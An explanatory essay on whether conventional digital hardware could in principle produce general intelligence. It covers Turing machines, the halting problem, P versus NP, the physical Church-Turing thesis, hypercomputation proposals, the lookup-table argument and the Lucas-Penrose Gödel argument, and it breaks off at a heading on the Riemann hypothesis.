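# Whether ordinary computers can in principle produce general intelligence, and what physical limits stand in the way

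## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, at about the level of a typical person. Nearly all attempts to build it use conventional hardware, meaning digital silicon chips, such as processors and graphics chips, that do not compute with quantum states. Some mathematicians, philosophers and physicists have argued that such hardware can never produce AGI, for reasons that range from theorems of logic to the energy a transistor uses. Others hold that nothing in mathematics or physics prevents it. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because the claim that computers can produce general intelligence raises three separate questions. Is there any possible program, written or not, that would have general intelligence? Can anyone find it? And can anyone run it with an acceptable amount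 of time and energy?

A program can exist even if nobody can run it or knows how to find it. A good student could write a program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end and working backwards to the best move. Nobody can run it, because there are far too many lines of play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* mentions numbers of around 400 digits whose prime factors nobody knows, and which existing machines and methods would very probably fail to find. For each of those numbers there is a tiny program that would print the factors almost instantly, but nobody knows which program it is.

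Finding a program can itself be a computation. When a company trains a neural network, one program adjusts billions of numbers until the resulting system performs well. Computation is therefore needed both to find a program and to run it. Even a sound argument that training must be too slow would not show that no generally intelligent program exists, or that running one would take too much computation.

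### Turing machines

Asking whether a program exists requires a definition of "program" that does not depend on a particular kind of computer. The usual choice is the Turing machine, a model Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules determines its next action and state from its current state and the symbol it is reading. If no rule applies, the machine halts.

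The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a machine with four rules that adds one to a number. A row of 1s stands for the number, so 111 is three, and the rest of the tape is filled with 0s. The machine starts in state A with its head on the leftmost 1.

| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | move right | A |
| A | 0 | write 1 | B |
| B | 1 | move left | B |
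| B | 0 | move right | C |

Starting on 111, the machine moves right three times and reaches a 0. It writes a 1 there, which makes the row 1111, and goes into state B. It then moves left four times, past the start of the row, and right once, back to the first 1. It is now in state C, which has no rule in the table, so it halts after nine steps with four 1s on the tape.

Turing machines with longer tables can multiply, sort lists or test whether a number is prime. A problem is computable if some Turing machine always finishes with the right answer, however much time and tape it uses. This definition matters because of the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules step by step.

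A table of rules is only text, so it can also go on a tape. In the encyclopedia's code, each rule becomes four blocks of 1s with single 0s between them. The first rule above becomes 10110101111, with one 1 for state A, two for the symbol 1, one for state A again and four for "move right". A universal Turing machine is one fixed machine that reads such a description, followed by an input, and produces whatever the described machine would have produced. Given the code for the add-one machine and a row of five 1s, it ends with a row of six. It usually takes many more steps than the original machine.

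Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from having finite memory. If any Turing machine has general intelligence, any ordinary computer with enough memory and time can run it, so the existence question does not depend on the chip's design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a practical version of this point among the advantages of digital systems, which is that the same AI can run on any digital computer that is powerful enough.

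### The halting problem

Some tasks are impossible for any Turing machine. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to write a single program that can determine, given any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop on that input or run forever. Running the program and watching is not enough, because a program that has not stopped after a year might stop tomorrow.

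Turing's work showed that no such program exists, and the proof is short. Suppose there were one, called H. We could use H to build another program, M, which takes a program's text as input. M first uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, M loops forever, and if it is no, M stops.

M can be given its own text as input. If M then stops, H must have answered "no", meaning that M does not stop. If M runs forever, H must have answered "yes", meaning that M stops. Either way H is wrong about M, so an H that is always right cannot exist.

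A problem is uncomputable when no single program gives the right answer in every case. Particular cases may still be easy. For example, the add-one machine clearly stops on any row of 1s. The term applies only to infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question is always computable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

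If a problem is proven uncomputable, no computer built on Turing's model can solve it, however fast it is. But proving that a problem is computable doesn't guarantee that anyone could build a computer to solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

### How to count running time

Computer scientists measure a program's running time by counting its steps and asking how the count grows with the size of the input, usually written n. The add-one machine takes 2n + 3 steps on a row of n 1s. Most programs take longer on some inputs than on others of the same size, so computer scientists usually count the steps in the worst case. They also usually ignore constant factors, since a machine twice as fast would change those anyway.

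Whether a program is practical depends on how quickly the number of steps it needs grows with the size of its input, n. For an input of size 100, a program that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, and one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the n² program finishes in ten millionths of a second and the 2ⁿ program in about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps the 2ⁿ program. On a computer twice as fast, it can handle an input of size 101 in the time it used to spend on 100, while the n² program can handle one of size 141.

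Counts like 2ⁿ are typical of brute-force search, which tries every candidate in turn until one passes a test. A puzzle with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work.

A problem is tractable if some program solves it in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³, and intractable otherwise. This is a rough guide to what people can do in practice. A program that needs n⁵⁰ steps is useless even though it counts as fast by this standard, and a program that needs 2ⁿ steps may work well if n never goes above 20.

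### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in tractable time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not P".) Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve the problem in tractable time needs no evidence.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all. But checking a given list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does instantly.

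A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a program can quickly translate any of them into it. A tractable method for one NP-hard problem would therefore yield a tractable method for every problem in NP. Fortnow writes that tens of thousands of problems in NP are known to be linked in this way, so either all of them have fast solutions or none does. His examples include finding groups of mutual friends and planning the shortest tour through a list of cities.

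Whether P equals NP is still an open problem, though Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe the two differ. A proof either way might change less in practice than one would expect. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing software keeps solving the cases people care about. "NP-hard" describes the worst case as inputs grow, so some instances can still be easy, and it may still be possible to find a good approximate answer.

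It also does not mean that a problem is known to need 2ⁿ steps. One NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, roughly, that any method for 3-SAT must take a number of steps that multiplies by some fixed factor with each added variable. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, though the result does not put 3-SAT in P. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* found that OpenAI's algorithm does better than exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so in practice that algorithm is still brute force.

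### FLOP and FLOP/s

The work an AI system does is usually measured in floating-point operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed rather than the amount of work. Writers on AI confuse the two fairly often.

For scale, Nvidia's B200, a graphics chip that companies use to train and run AI models, performs a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a fairly low precision that suits neural networks. That is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. The chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so it performs about 2 × 10¹² operations per joule. These are peak figures, and real programs run slower. Even at peak speed, the chip would need some 20 million years to run the 2ⁿ program above on an input of size 100, if each step were a single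 FLOP.

### What counts as general intelligence

The definition at the start of this section is close to the one Genewein and colleagues use, "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks". This standard is modest in that a system only has to match a typical person, rather than the best expert, and only on most tasks. It can make mistakes, as people do, and still qualify. The standard is more demanding in breadth, because a program that plays Go better than anyone alive but can do nothing else falls well short. Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models outdo people at many things but still lack the breadth needed to meet the definition.

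Superintelligence means ability far above the human level across almost every kind of task, so it is a higher standard than general intelligence. A limit that rules out a perfect or all-powerful problem-solver may still allow one that matches an ordinary person.

The definition also concerns only what a system can do, not whether it is conscious, that is, has any experience. Researchers could in principle establish that a machine performs all the relevant tasks and still not know whether it feels anything. Consciousness would matter to the question only if some of the tasks required it, and that would need a separate argument.

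### Hard limits and bottlenecks

A hard limit is a bound set by physical law or mathematics that no engineering can overcome. The halting problem and the speed of light both set such limits. A bottleneck is a constraint of present engineering, supply or money that people can in principle relieve, such as too few chips, too little electricity or too small a budget. Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish the fundamental physical and mathematical limits on any intelligent system from the frictions that might slow AI development. For example, they list a shortage of good training data as a possible blocker, and suggest that developers may get around it by training systems on data that the systems generate themselves.

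Bottlenecks can still matter a great deal, since one that takes fifty years to clear could delay AGI by that long. A hard limit prevents AGI only if general intelligence needs more than the limit allows, so anyone arguing from a hard limit has to show both where it lies and how much general intelligence requires.

Some limits are difficult to classify. If P differs from NP, there is a hard limit on what any program can solve quickly in the worst case, but nobody has proved that they differ. A limit can also be hard for one technology but not for computing in general. The size of atoms limits how small a silicon transistor can be, but it does not by itself limit how many transistors a building can hold.

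## Whether a computer can imitate any physical system (from 1936)

The usual argument that some program could have general intelligence is that a brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. This argument needs a claim about physics that nobody has proved. People often credit the argument to the Church-Turing thesis of 1936, which covers something much narrower.

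### What Church and Turing claimed

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church were each trying to show that no method could determine, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it is provable. To do that, they needed an exact definition of "method". *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for what logicians call an effective method. The method must have a finite number of exact instructions, produce the result in a finite number of steps, be something a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity from that person.

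Turing argued for the thesis by analysing what such a person does. Someone calculating on squared paper can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at a glance, and shift attention only a limited distance at a time. Their next action depends on the symbols in view and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. A finite table can therefore list what the person does in every case, and a Turing machine can follow that table. The states of mind can be arbitrarily rich, because the table only has to record what each one leads the person to do.

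Church used a different definition, based on repeated substitution in formulas. Turing soon proved that it covers exactly the same functions as his own, and every later attempt to define an effective method has turned out to cover the same ones. Few logicians doubt the thesis, and most count this agreement as strong evidence for it.

However, the thesis only concerns what people can do by following rules without thinking. As far as anyone knows, a brain that recognises a face is not following written instructions. A machine or an organ that works in some other way might do things that no Turing machine can, and nothing Church or Turing proved in 1936 rules that out. Copeland uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for inferring from the thesis that a Turing machine could reproduce mental processes.

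The mistake is common. John Searle, a philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating a brain follows trivially from Church's thesis. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes its writer's astonishment at finding the same error in the printed text of their own encyclopedia article on AI. The agreement among definitions is not evidence about other kinds of machine, because they all define what a person can calculate by rule.

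### From calculation to physics

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took a step towards machines in general by considering "discrete state machines", which jump between definite states. His example was a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A table with six entries gives the wheel's next position for each current position and lever setting, so a digital computer that stores the table can predict what the wheel will do.

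A digital computer with enough storage and speed can also imitate far bigger machines. Turing calculated that a computer whose memory is 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, has 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Nobody could write out a table with an entry for each state, but a short set of rules can generate any entry when the imitating computer needs it.

Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete state machine. Nerve impulses vary continuously, and a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He replied that an imitation doesn't have to be exact. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π. But it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14,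 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. This is only one simple case, and it assumes the computer can get the probabilities about right.

In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, asked what a machine could calculate if it did not work like a person with a pencil, for example because many of its parts change at once. He set out four principles for such machines. Among other things, they require that parts have a minimum size, that signals have a maximum speed, that there is a finite number of kinds of part, and that each change depends only on a part's immediate surroundings. He then proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a machine obeying these principles can. Roughly speaking, each part has only finitely many possible surroundings, so a finite table covers every local change, and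 a Turing machine can apply that table to one part after another.

Gandy's proof depends on the physical limits. He pointed out that Newton's physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, also allows machines that can compute things no Turing machine can. The proof applies only to machines with separate parts that change in distinct steps, so it doesn't cover a system that varies continuously, as a brain appears to.

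In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed the principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite system that could physically exist. A Turing machine cannot do this if classical physics is true, because classical quantities such as position vary continuously and a Turing machine handles only discrete symbols. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and asserted, without proof, that it could simulate every such system. An ordinary computer can compute everything a quantum computer can, though it may need far more time.

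The physicist Stephen Wolfram independently proposed a similar principle in the same year. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir have since combined the two into a version that does not require perfect simulation. It states that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. This is the form of the physical Church-Turing thesis that matters for AGI on conventional hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its truth as an open question.

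The basic rules of quantum theory leave open whether a computer can imitate any physical system. They require that an isolated system evolve in a way that could in principle run backwards and that keeps the total probability at one. A hypothetical process could take a number i and a switch, and flip the switch if and only if the i-th program eventually halts. Doing this twice restores the original state, so the process satisfies those rules, yet no Turing machine could predict its results for every i. This example does not show that nature contains any such process.

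### The simulation argument

The argument from the brain to AGI has three premises.

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer with enough memory and time can simulate any finite physical system to whatever accuracy is needed.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, could do the cognitive tasks that the brain does.

If all three are true, some program has general intelligence.

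The claim that brains are finite physical systems is empirical, and a great deal of evidence supports it. Turing discussed the view that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, but critics of AGI need not hold any such view. For example, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe their position as strict materialism, but object that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to simulate a brain.

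If general intelligence is defined by what a system can do, it follows almost directly that an accurate simulation of a brain could do the brain's tasks. Although a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated brain would produce answers, plans and instructions to a body, which are as useful as those from a real brain.

The argument's conjecture is that computers can simulate any finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that such simulation is approximate, and that whether a close enough approximation is possible varies from system to system. However, the argument only needs the claim to be true of brains. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry on the Church-Turing thesis calls it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

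The accuracy needed is probably limited too. Brains are warm and noisy, and a neuron given the same stimulus twice does not respond in exactly the same way. People keep their abilities regardless, so those abilities presumably don't depend on details finer than the noise, and a simulation could get such details wrong without losing anything important. Its behavior would soon diverge from that of the brain it copied, but the original brain might equally well have behaved that way. AGI requires the abilities of a typical person, not a prediction of what one particular person will say. This reasoning would fail if some of the apparent noise turned out to be a signal that the brain relies on.

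A weaker thesis about physics may also be enough. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini separates a "bold" thesis about all physical processes from a "modest" one, which covers only processes that a finite observer could use to obtain the values of a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a process needs inputs and outputs that people can read without error, a fixed rule that connects them, and a way for the user to choose the input and repeat the run. The device must also be buildable and reliable.

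If people could reliably answer a class of questions that no program can answer, their brains would come close to being such a device, and the modest thesis would be false. According to the encyclopedia, every computing device anyone has built or is building computes only what Turing machines can. That is decent evidence for the modest thesis, though it comes only from devices that people designed, not from brains.

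### Proposals for computing beyond Turing machines

Mathematicians and physicists have described several processes that would disprove the physical Church-Turing thesis if they existed. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found one of the best known in 1981, when they studied the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes how sound and light spread. They found a starting state that a Turing machine can compute to any desired accuracy, but that the equation turns into a state no Turing machine can compute in the same way.

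This can happen because a wave that converges on a point from all directions builds up there, and its height at that point depends on both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave. A ripple can be very low and still have a noticeable slope if it is narrow enough. By adding narrower and narrower ripples, one can construct a wave whose heights are all computable but whose slopes are not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. There is some reason to doubt it, because the construction needs arbitrarily small ripples, and sound in air has none smaller than the gaps between molecules. Even if the state were possible, some program would still print the first six digits of the later height, and another would print the first six hundred. A brain could gain something from such a wave only if its abilities depended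 on an unlimited number of digits.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that networks of simple artificial neurons can also go beyond Turing machines if their connection strengths can be any real numbers, specified with infinite precision. For example, one connection strength could be a number between 0 and 1 whose n-th binary digit is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network could then solve the halting problem by reading off the digits in turn. Its extra power comes entirely from that number, which already contains all the answers. If the strengths are ordinary fractions, the same kind of network computes only what a Turing machine can.

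This would require unlimited precision. If the number were stored as the length of a rod up to a metre long, reading its 50th binary digit would mean measuring the rod to within about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the radius of a proton, and the halting problem involves infinitely many digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that anyone could prepare or measure an uncomputable quantity with unlimited precision.

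In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise removes the extra power. If a network's continuous values are subject to random disturbances, however small, and its answers must be right with a fixed margin over chance, it can compute no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape.

Noise blurs together values that are very close. If it disturbs a neuron's activity by about one part in a hundred, the rest of the network can distinguish only about a hundred levels of that activity. A network of finitely many such neurons therefore has only finitely many states it can reliably use. Every real computer also has finite memory, so this limit is no disadvantage compared with conventional hardware. Since real neurons are noisy, Siegelmann and Sontag's result gives little reason to think that brains compute anything a digital computer cannot.

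Other proposals rely on an infinite number of steps. An accelerating Turing machine does each step in half the time of the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. To solve the halting problem, it writes "0", simulates the given program, and changes the "0" to "1" if the program stops. The digit written when the time is up is the right answer. But if the first step took a nanosecond, then after 30 halvings light could cross only about the width of an atom during a step. The machine's working parts would have to be smaller than that and keep shrinking.

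A relativistic computer avoids the problem by running at normal speed. Its user falls into a large rotating black hole while the computer stays outside and runs forever. On some solutions of Einstein's equations, signals from the computer's entire infinite future reach the user within a finite time on the user's watch. István Németi and his colleagues argue that this doesn't conflict with any accepted principle of physics and that people might build such a computer some day. The device exposes a gap in Gandy's argument, because it is deterministic and has discrete parts but falls outside his principles. It is a much weaker challenge to AGI, because nothing like it happens in the brain.

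Randomness breaks the bold thesis more easily. If radioactive decay is truly random, a record of whether an atom decayed in each successive second, continued forever, will almost certainly be a sequence that no Turing machine can produce. This is because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and vastly more infinite sequences. But nobody can use the record to answer a question of their choosing. A computer can also have its own random source, and Turing noted that an observer could not normally tell if it used the digits of π instead.

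A computer can also simulate a system and still be unable to answer some questions about it. The halting problem is one example, because a computer can imitate any program step by step but cannot always predict whether the program will stop. In quantum physics, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues showed that determining whether certain materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next is at least as hard as the halting problem, although Cubitt admits that the model materials in the proofs are somewhat artificial. These results limit what anyone can predict about a system in general, but they don't prevent a computer from imitating the system for an hour or a century.

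### The lookup table

A separate argument shows, without assuming anything about physics, that there is a program that could pass Turing's test for thinking, in which a machine tries to be taken for a person in typed conversation. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, published the argument in 1956 as an objection to the test. They pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a sort of dictionary.

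If a typed conversation can contain up to 10,000 characters (about 1,700 words) chosen from 100 symbols, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, possible conversations of the full length, and shorter ones add only about 1%. At every point in each conversation, there is something a typical person might say next. A table could list all of those replies, and a very simple program could look up and print the right one. Because the table is finite, a Turing machine can use it, and the resulting conversation would be just like one with a person.

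The argument holds even if the brain relies on uncomputable physics or an immaterial soul, because only finitely many different messages can reach it within the limit, and it gives a finite reply to each. If its replies are partly random, the table can contain any one set of replies that the person might have given. The argument also applies to camera images and the movements of a robot's arm. Recorded to a finite precision over a limited time, such as a human life, these also form a finite list of possibilities.

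The table is far too large to store. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could hold one entry, storing the table would take 10¹⁹⁹²⁰ universes. A table that fit in one universe could only handle conversations of up to 40 characters.

Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a machine could pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in a table, without doing anything we would normally call thinking. Copeland replies, in his introduction to Turing's paper, that Turing was offering a test for use in the actual world, where no such table could exist, and not a definition of thinking. Turing himself regarded speed as the main obstacle. When the mathematician Max Newman complained in a 1952 discussion that a machine would need billions of years to play perfect chess by brute force, Turing answered that the "time factor" would involve all the real technical difficulty.

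For any behaviour of limited length, there is a program that produces it, because a lookup table can do so. The dispute over AGI for such behaviour is therefore about the program's size and speed, and about whether anyone can find it. A proof that people can do something uncomputable would have to concern an unlimited series of questions.

The simulation argument is still needed because it suggests that a much smaller program exists. The memory required to simulate a brain depends on the brain's size and the accuracy needed, not on the number of conversations the brain could have. If brains depended on physics that no Turing machine can simulate, a program that could match a person for an hour would still exist, but the smallest such program might be far too large for any computer to hold.

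## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds are not machines (from 1951)

The best-known attempt to prove that people can do something uncomputable starts from a 1931 theorem by the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel. The theorem limits what any fixed set of mathematical rules can prove. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that people, unlike computers, can see past this limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if they are right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle. Most logicians who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

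### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms, or starting assumptions, with fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite chain of these derivations, and a computer can check each one. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

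By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic has an arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. To construct such a statement, Gödel gave each proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about whole numbers. He then built a statement, G, that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G.

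If the system proved G, the proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. It would then have proved both G and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

A similar result follows more quickly from the halting problem. Suppose a system could prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts" and no false ones. A computer could then find out whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs for a proof that it never halts. Eventually, either the program would halt or the proof would turn up. But no computer can solve the halting problem, so a system that proves no false statements of this form cannot prove all the true ones.

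Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. By the reasoning above, the system can prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. Adding G as an axiom doesn't remove the limitation, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable statement of its own.

### Gödel's disjunction

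In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and never makes a mistake. Suppose a Turing machine could list exactly the statements that this person could ever prove. Those statements would be the theorems of a formal system, and all of them would be true. But some true statement of the system would be missing from the list, so the mathematician could neither prove nor disprove it.

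It follows that either no Turing machine can match the idealised mathematician, or there are mathematical questions that people could never settle. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) rigorously proves it from explicit assumptions about truth and provability.

Gödel thought that both options were evidence against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it must also surpass the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. If some mathematical questions can never be settled, he argued, then mathematics cannot be a human creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what it creates. The last inference is doubtful, because people invented chess and still nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a draw.

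Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can in principle settle every mathematical question, but he didn't think he could prove either claim. According to Koellner, Gödel expected the first claim to become provable once logicians resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed that Gödel's theorem by itself shows that minds are not machines, a claim Gödel had not made.

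1. Suppose some machine can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can establish are the theorems of a formal system, F.
3. We know that F is consistent. (This is the step that requires us to know that our own reasoning is consistent, since by step 1 F can prove whatever we can.)
4. By Gödel's theorem, F has a statement G that is true but that the machine cannot establish.
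5. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
6. So the mathematician can establish something the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Lucas described the dispute as a game. The mechanist, who holds that minds are machines, names a particular machine, and Lucas finds a truth that it cannot produce. The mechanist may then improve the machine, but the improved machine has its own G. Even a machine that adds each new G to its axioms, without end, does so by a finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to that rule too.

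The undecidability of the halting problem is simpler to prove than Gödel's theorem and applies directly to Turing machines, and Lucas later acknowledged that it would have been an easier starting point. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he chose Gödel's theorem because it also provides a particular statement that a person can apparently see to be true.

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), applying it to whatever procedure mathematicians use to judge whether a proof is valid. He found it implausible that this procedure could be too complicated for anyone to recognise as reliable, because mathematicians convince one another by breaking proofs into steps that each of them can see to be correct. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the simulation argument for AGI fails,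 because it assumes that computers can simulate any finite physical system, including brains.

### Replies to the argument

Turing had answered an early form of the argument in 1950, and his reply bears on step 1. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, so they have no reason to feel superior when a machine fails on one question. He added that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them, since another machine might answer correctly. Lucas responded that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and that one difference is enough to show they differ.

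Turing's point about mistakes is stronger than this response allows. Gödel's theorem limits machines that never contradict themselves and never retract a statement. A machine that can revise its answers can do more. For example, a program could guess that a given program never halts, run it, and change the answer if it halts. The final answer is right in every case, although nobody can always tell when it is final. Lucas considered machines that adopt axioms provisionally and drop them if they lead to a contradiction, and replied that Gödel's method would work on their rules as well. But the statements such a machine ends up keeping need not be the theorems of any formal system, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

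The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked step 3 in 1960, in response to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. He observed that a person can prove that *if* the machine's system F is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that F is consistent, which is unlikely if the machine is very complicated. Without that knowledge, the person has no advantage over the machine.

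Lucas accepted that nobody can give an absolute proof of consistency. He argued that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, rather than part of how they reason. That may well be true, but a person can be willing to correct contradictions without knowing whether any remain. In the early 1930s, for example, Church published a system of logic intended as a foundation for mathematics, and in 1935 his students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser proved it inconsistent.

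Paul Benacerraf, another American philosopher, pointed out in 1967 that step 4 requires knowing the machine's program, because nobody can write down G without knowing the rules of F. A person could therefore be a machine without knowing which one, and could even have a printout of their own program without recognising it. At most, the argument shows that nobody can know both which machine they are and that it is consistent.

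The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the rules of a program simulating a brain would describe neurons, not arithmetic. Someone reading those rules would therefore have no way to see that all the mathematical statements the simulated person eventually accepts are consistent.

Solomon Feferman, a logician who edited Gödel's collected works, criticised the picture of mathematics behind steps 1 and 2. Mathematicians find proofs through hunches, analogies and experience, not by working through the consequences of axioms in order. This does not rule out that they are machines, because Gödel's theorem concerns only which statements they can eventually prove. Those could all be theorems of a single formal system, however people discover them.

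Koellner asked whether a better version of the argument could work. He set out a system, EAT, that seems to include every assumption Lucas and other early defenders made about truth and about what machines and idealised minds can prove. Gödel's disjunction can be proved in EAT, but results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that EAT cannot be used to prove that minds surpass machines. A successful argument would therefore need an assumption that these defenders did not supply.

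### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that relies on a person's general confidence in their own reasoning, rather than on inspecting a machine's rules and judging them consistent.

1. Suppose I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures everything I can establish beyond doubt.
2. I know that whatever I establish beyond doubt is true, so if I am F, everything F proves is true.
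3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. If I am F, everything F′ proves is also true, so F′ is consistent.
4. Therefore, if I am F, the statement G′ that Gödel's method constructs for F′ is true.
5. I have just derived G′ from the assumption that I am F, so F′ can prove G′. But a consistent system cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F is.

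This answers Benacerraf's objection, because I no longer need to know which machine I am. The weak point is now step 2. Chalmers argued that assuming we know our reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines.

Suppose Alice is certain that everything she establishes beyond doubt is true. Let K be the sentence "Alice will never establish K beyond doubt". If she established K, it would be false, so she concludes that she will never establish it. But that conclusion is K itself, which means she has now established K, a contradiction. The reasoning assumes that Alice knows her own soundness, but it does not depend on whether she is a computer. Penrose therefore cannot blame the contradiction in his own argument on the assumption that he is a machine.

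In 1998 Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford traced the problem with Penrose's arguments to words such as "know", which he uses sometimes in a precise sense and sometimes in an everyday one. Later work has tried to make the argument precise. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) found that it needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability, and built a system, DTK, that has them. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument fails there. In *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern showed that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. He also found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only by relying on a feature he considers pathological.

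Even a successful argument of this kind would not rule out AGI as defined here. The argument concerns an idealised mathematician who never errs, whereas AGI only has to match a typical person, and most people have never followed a proof of Gödel's theorem. Lucas accepted that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it. The lookup table shows that one program could simulate all of it over a limited time.

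### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

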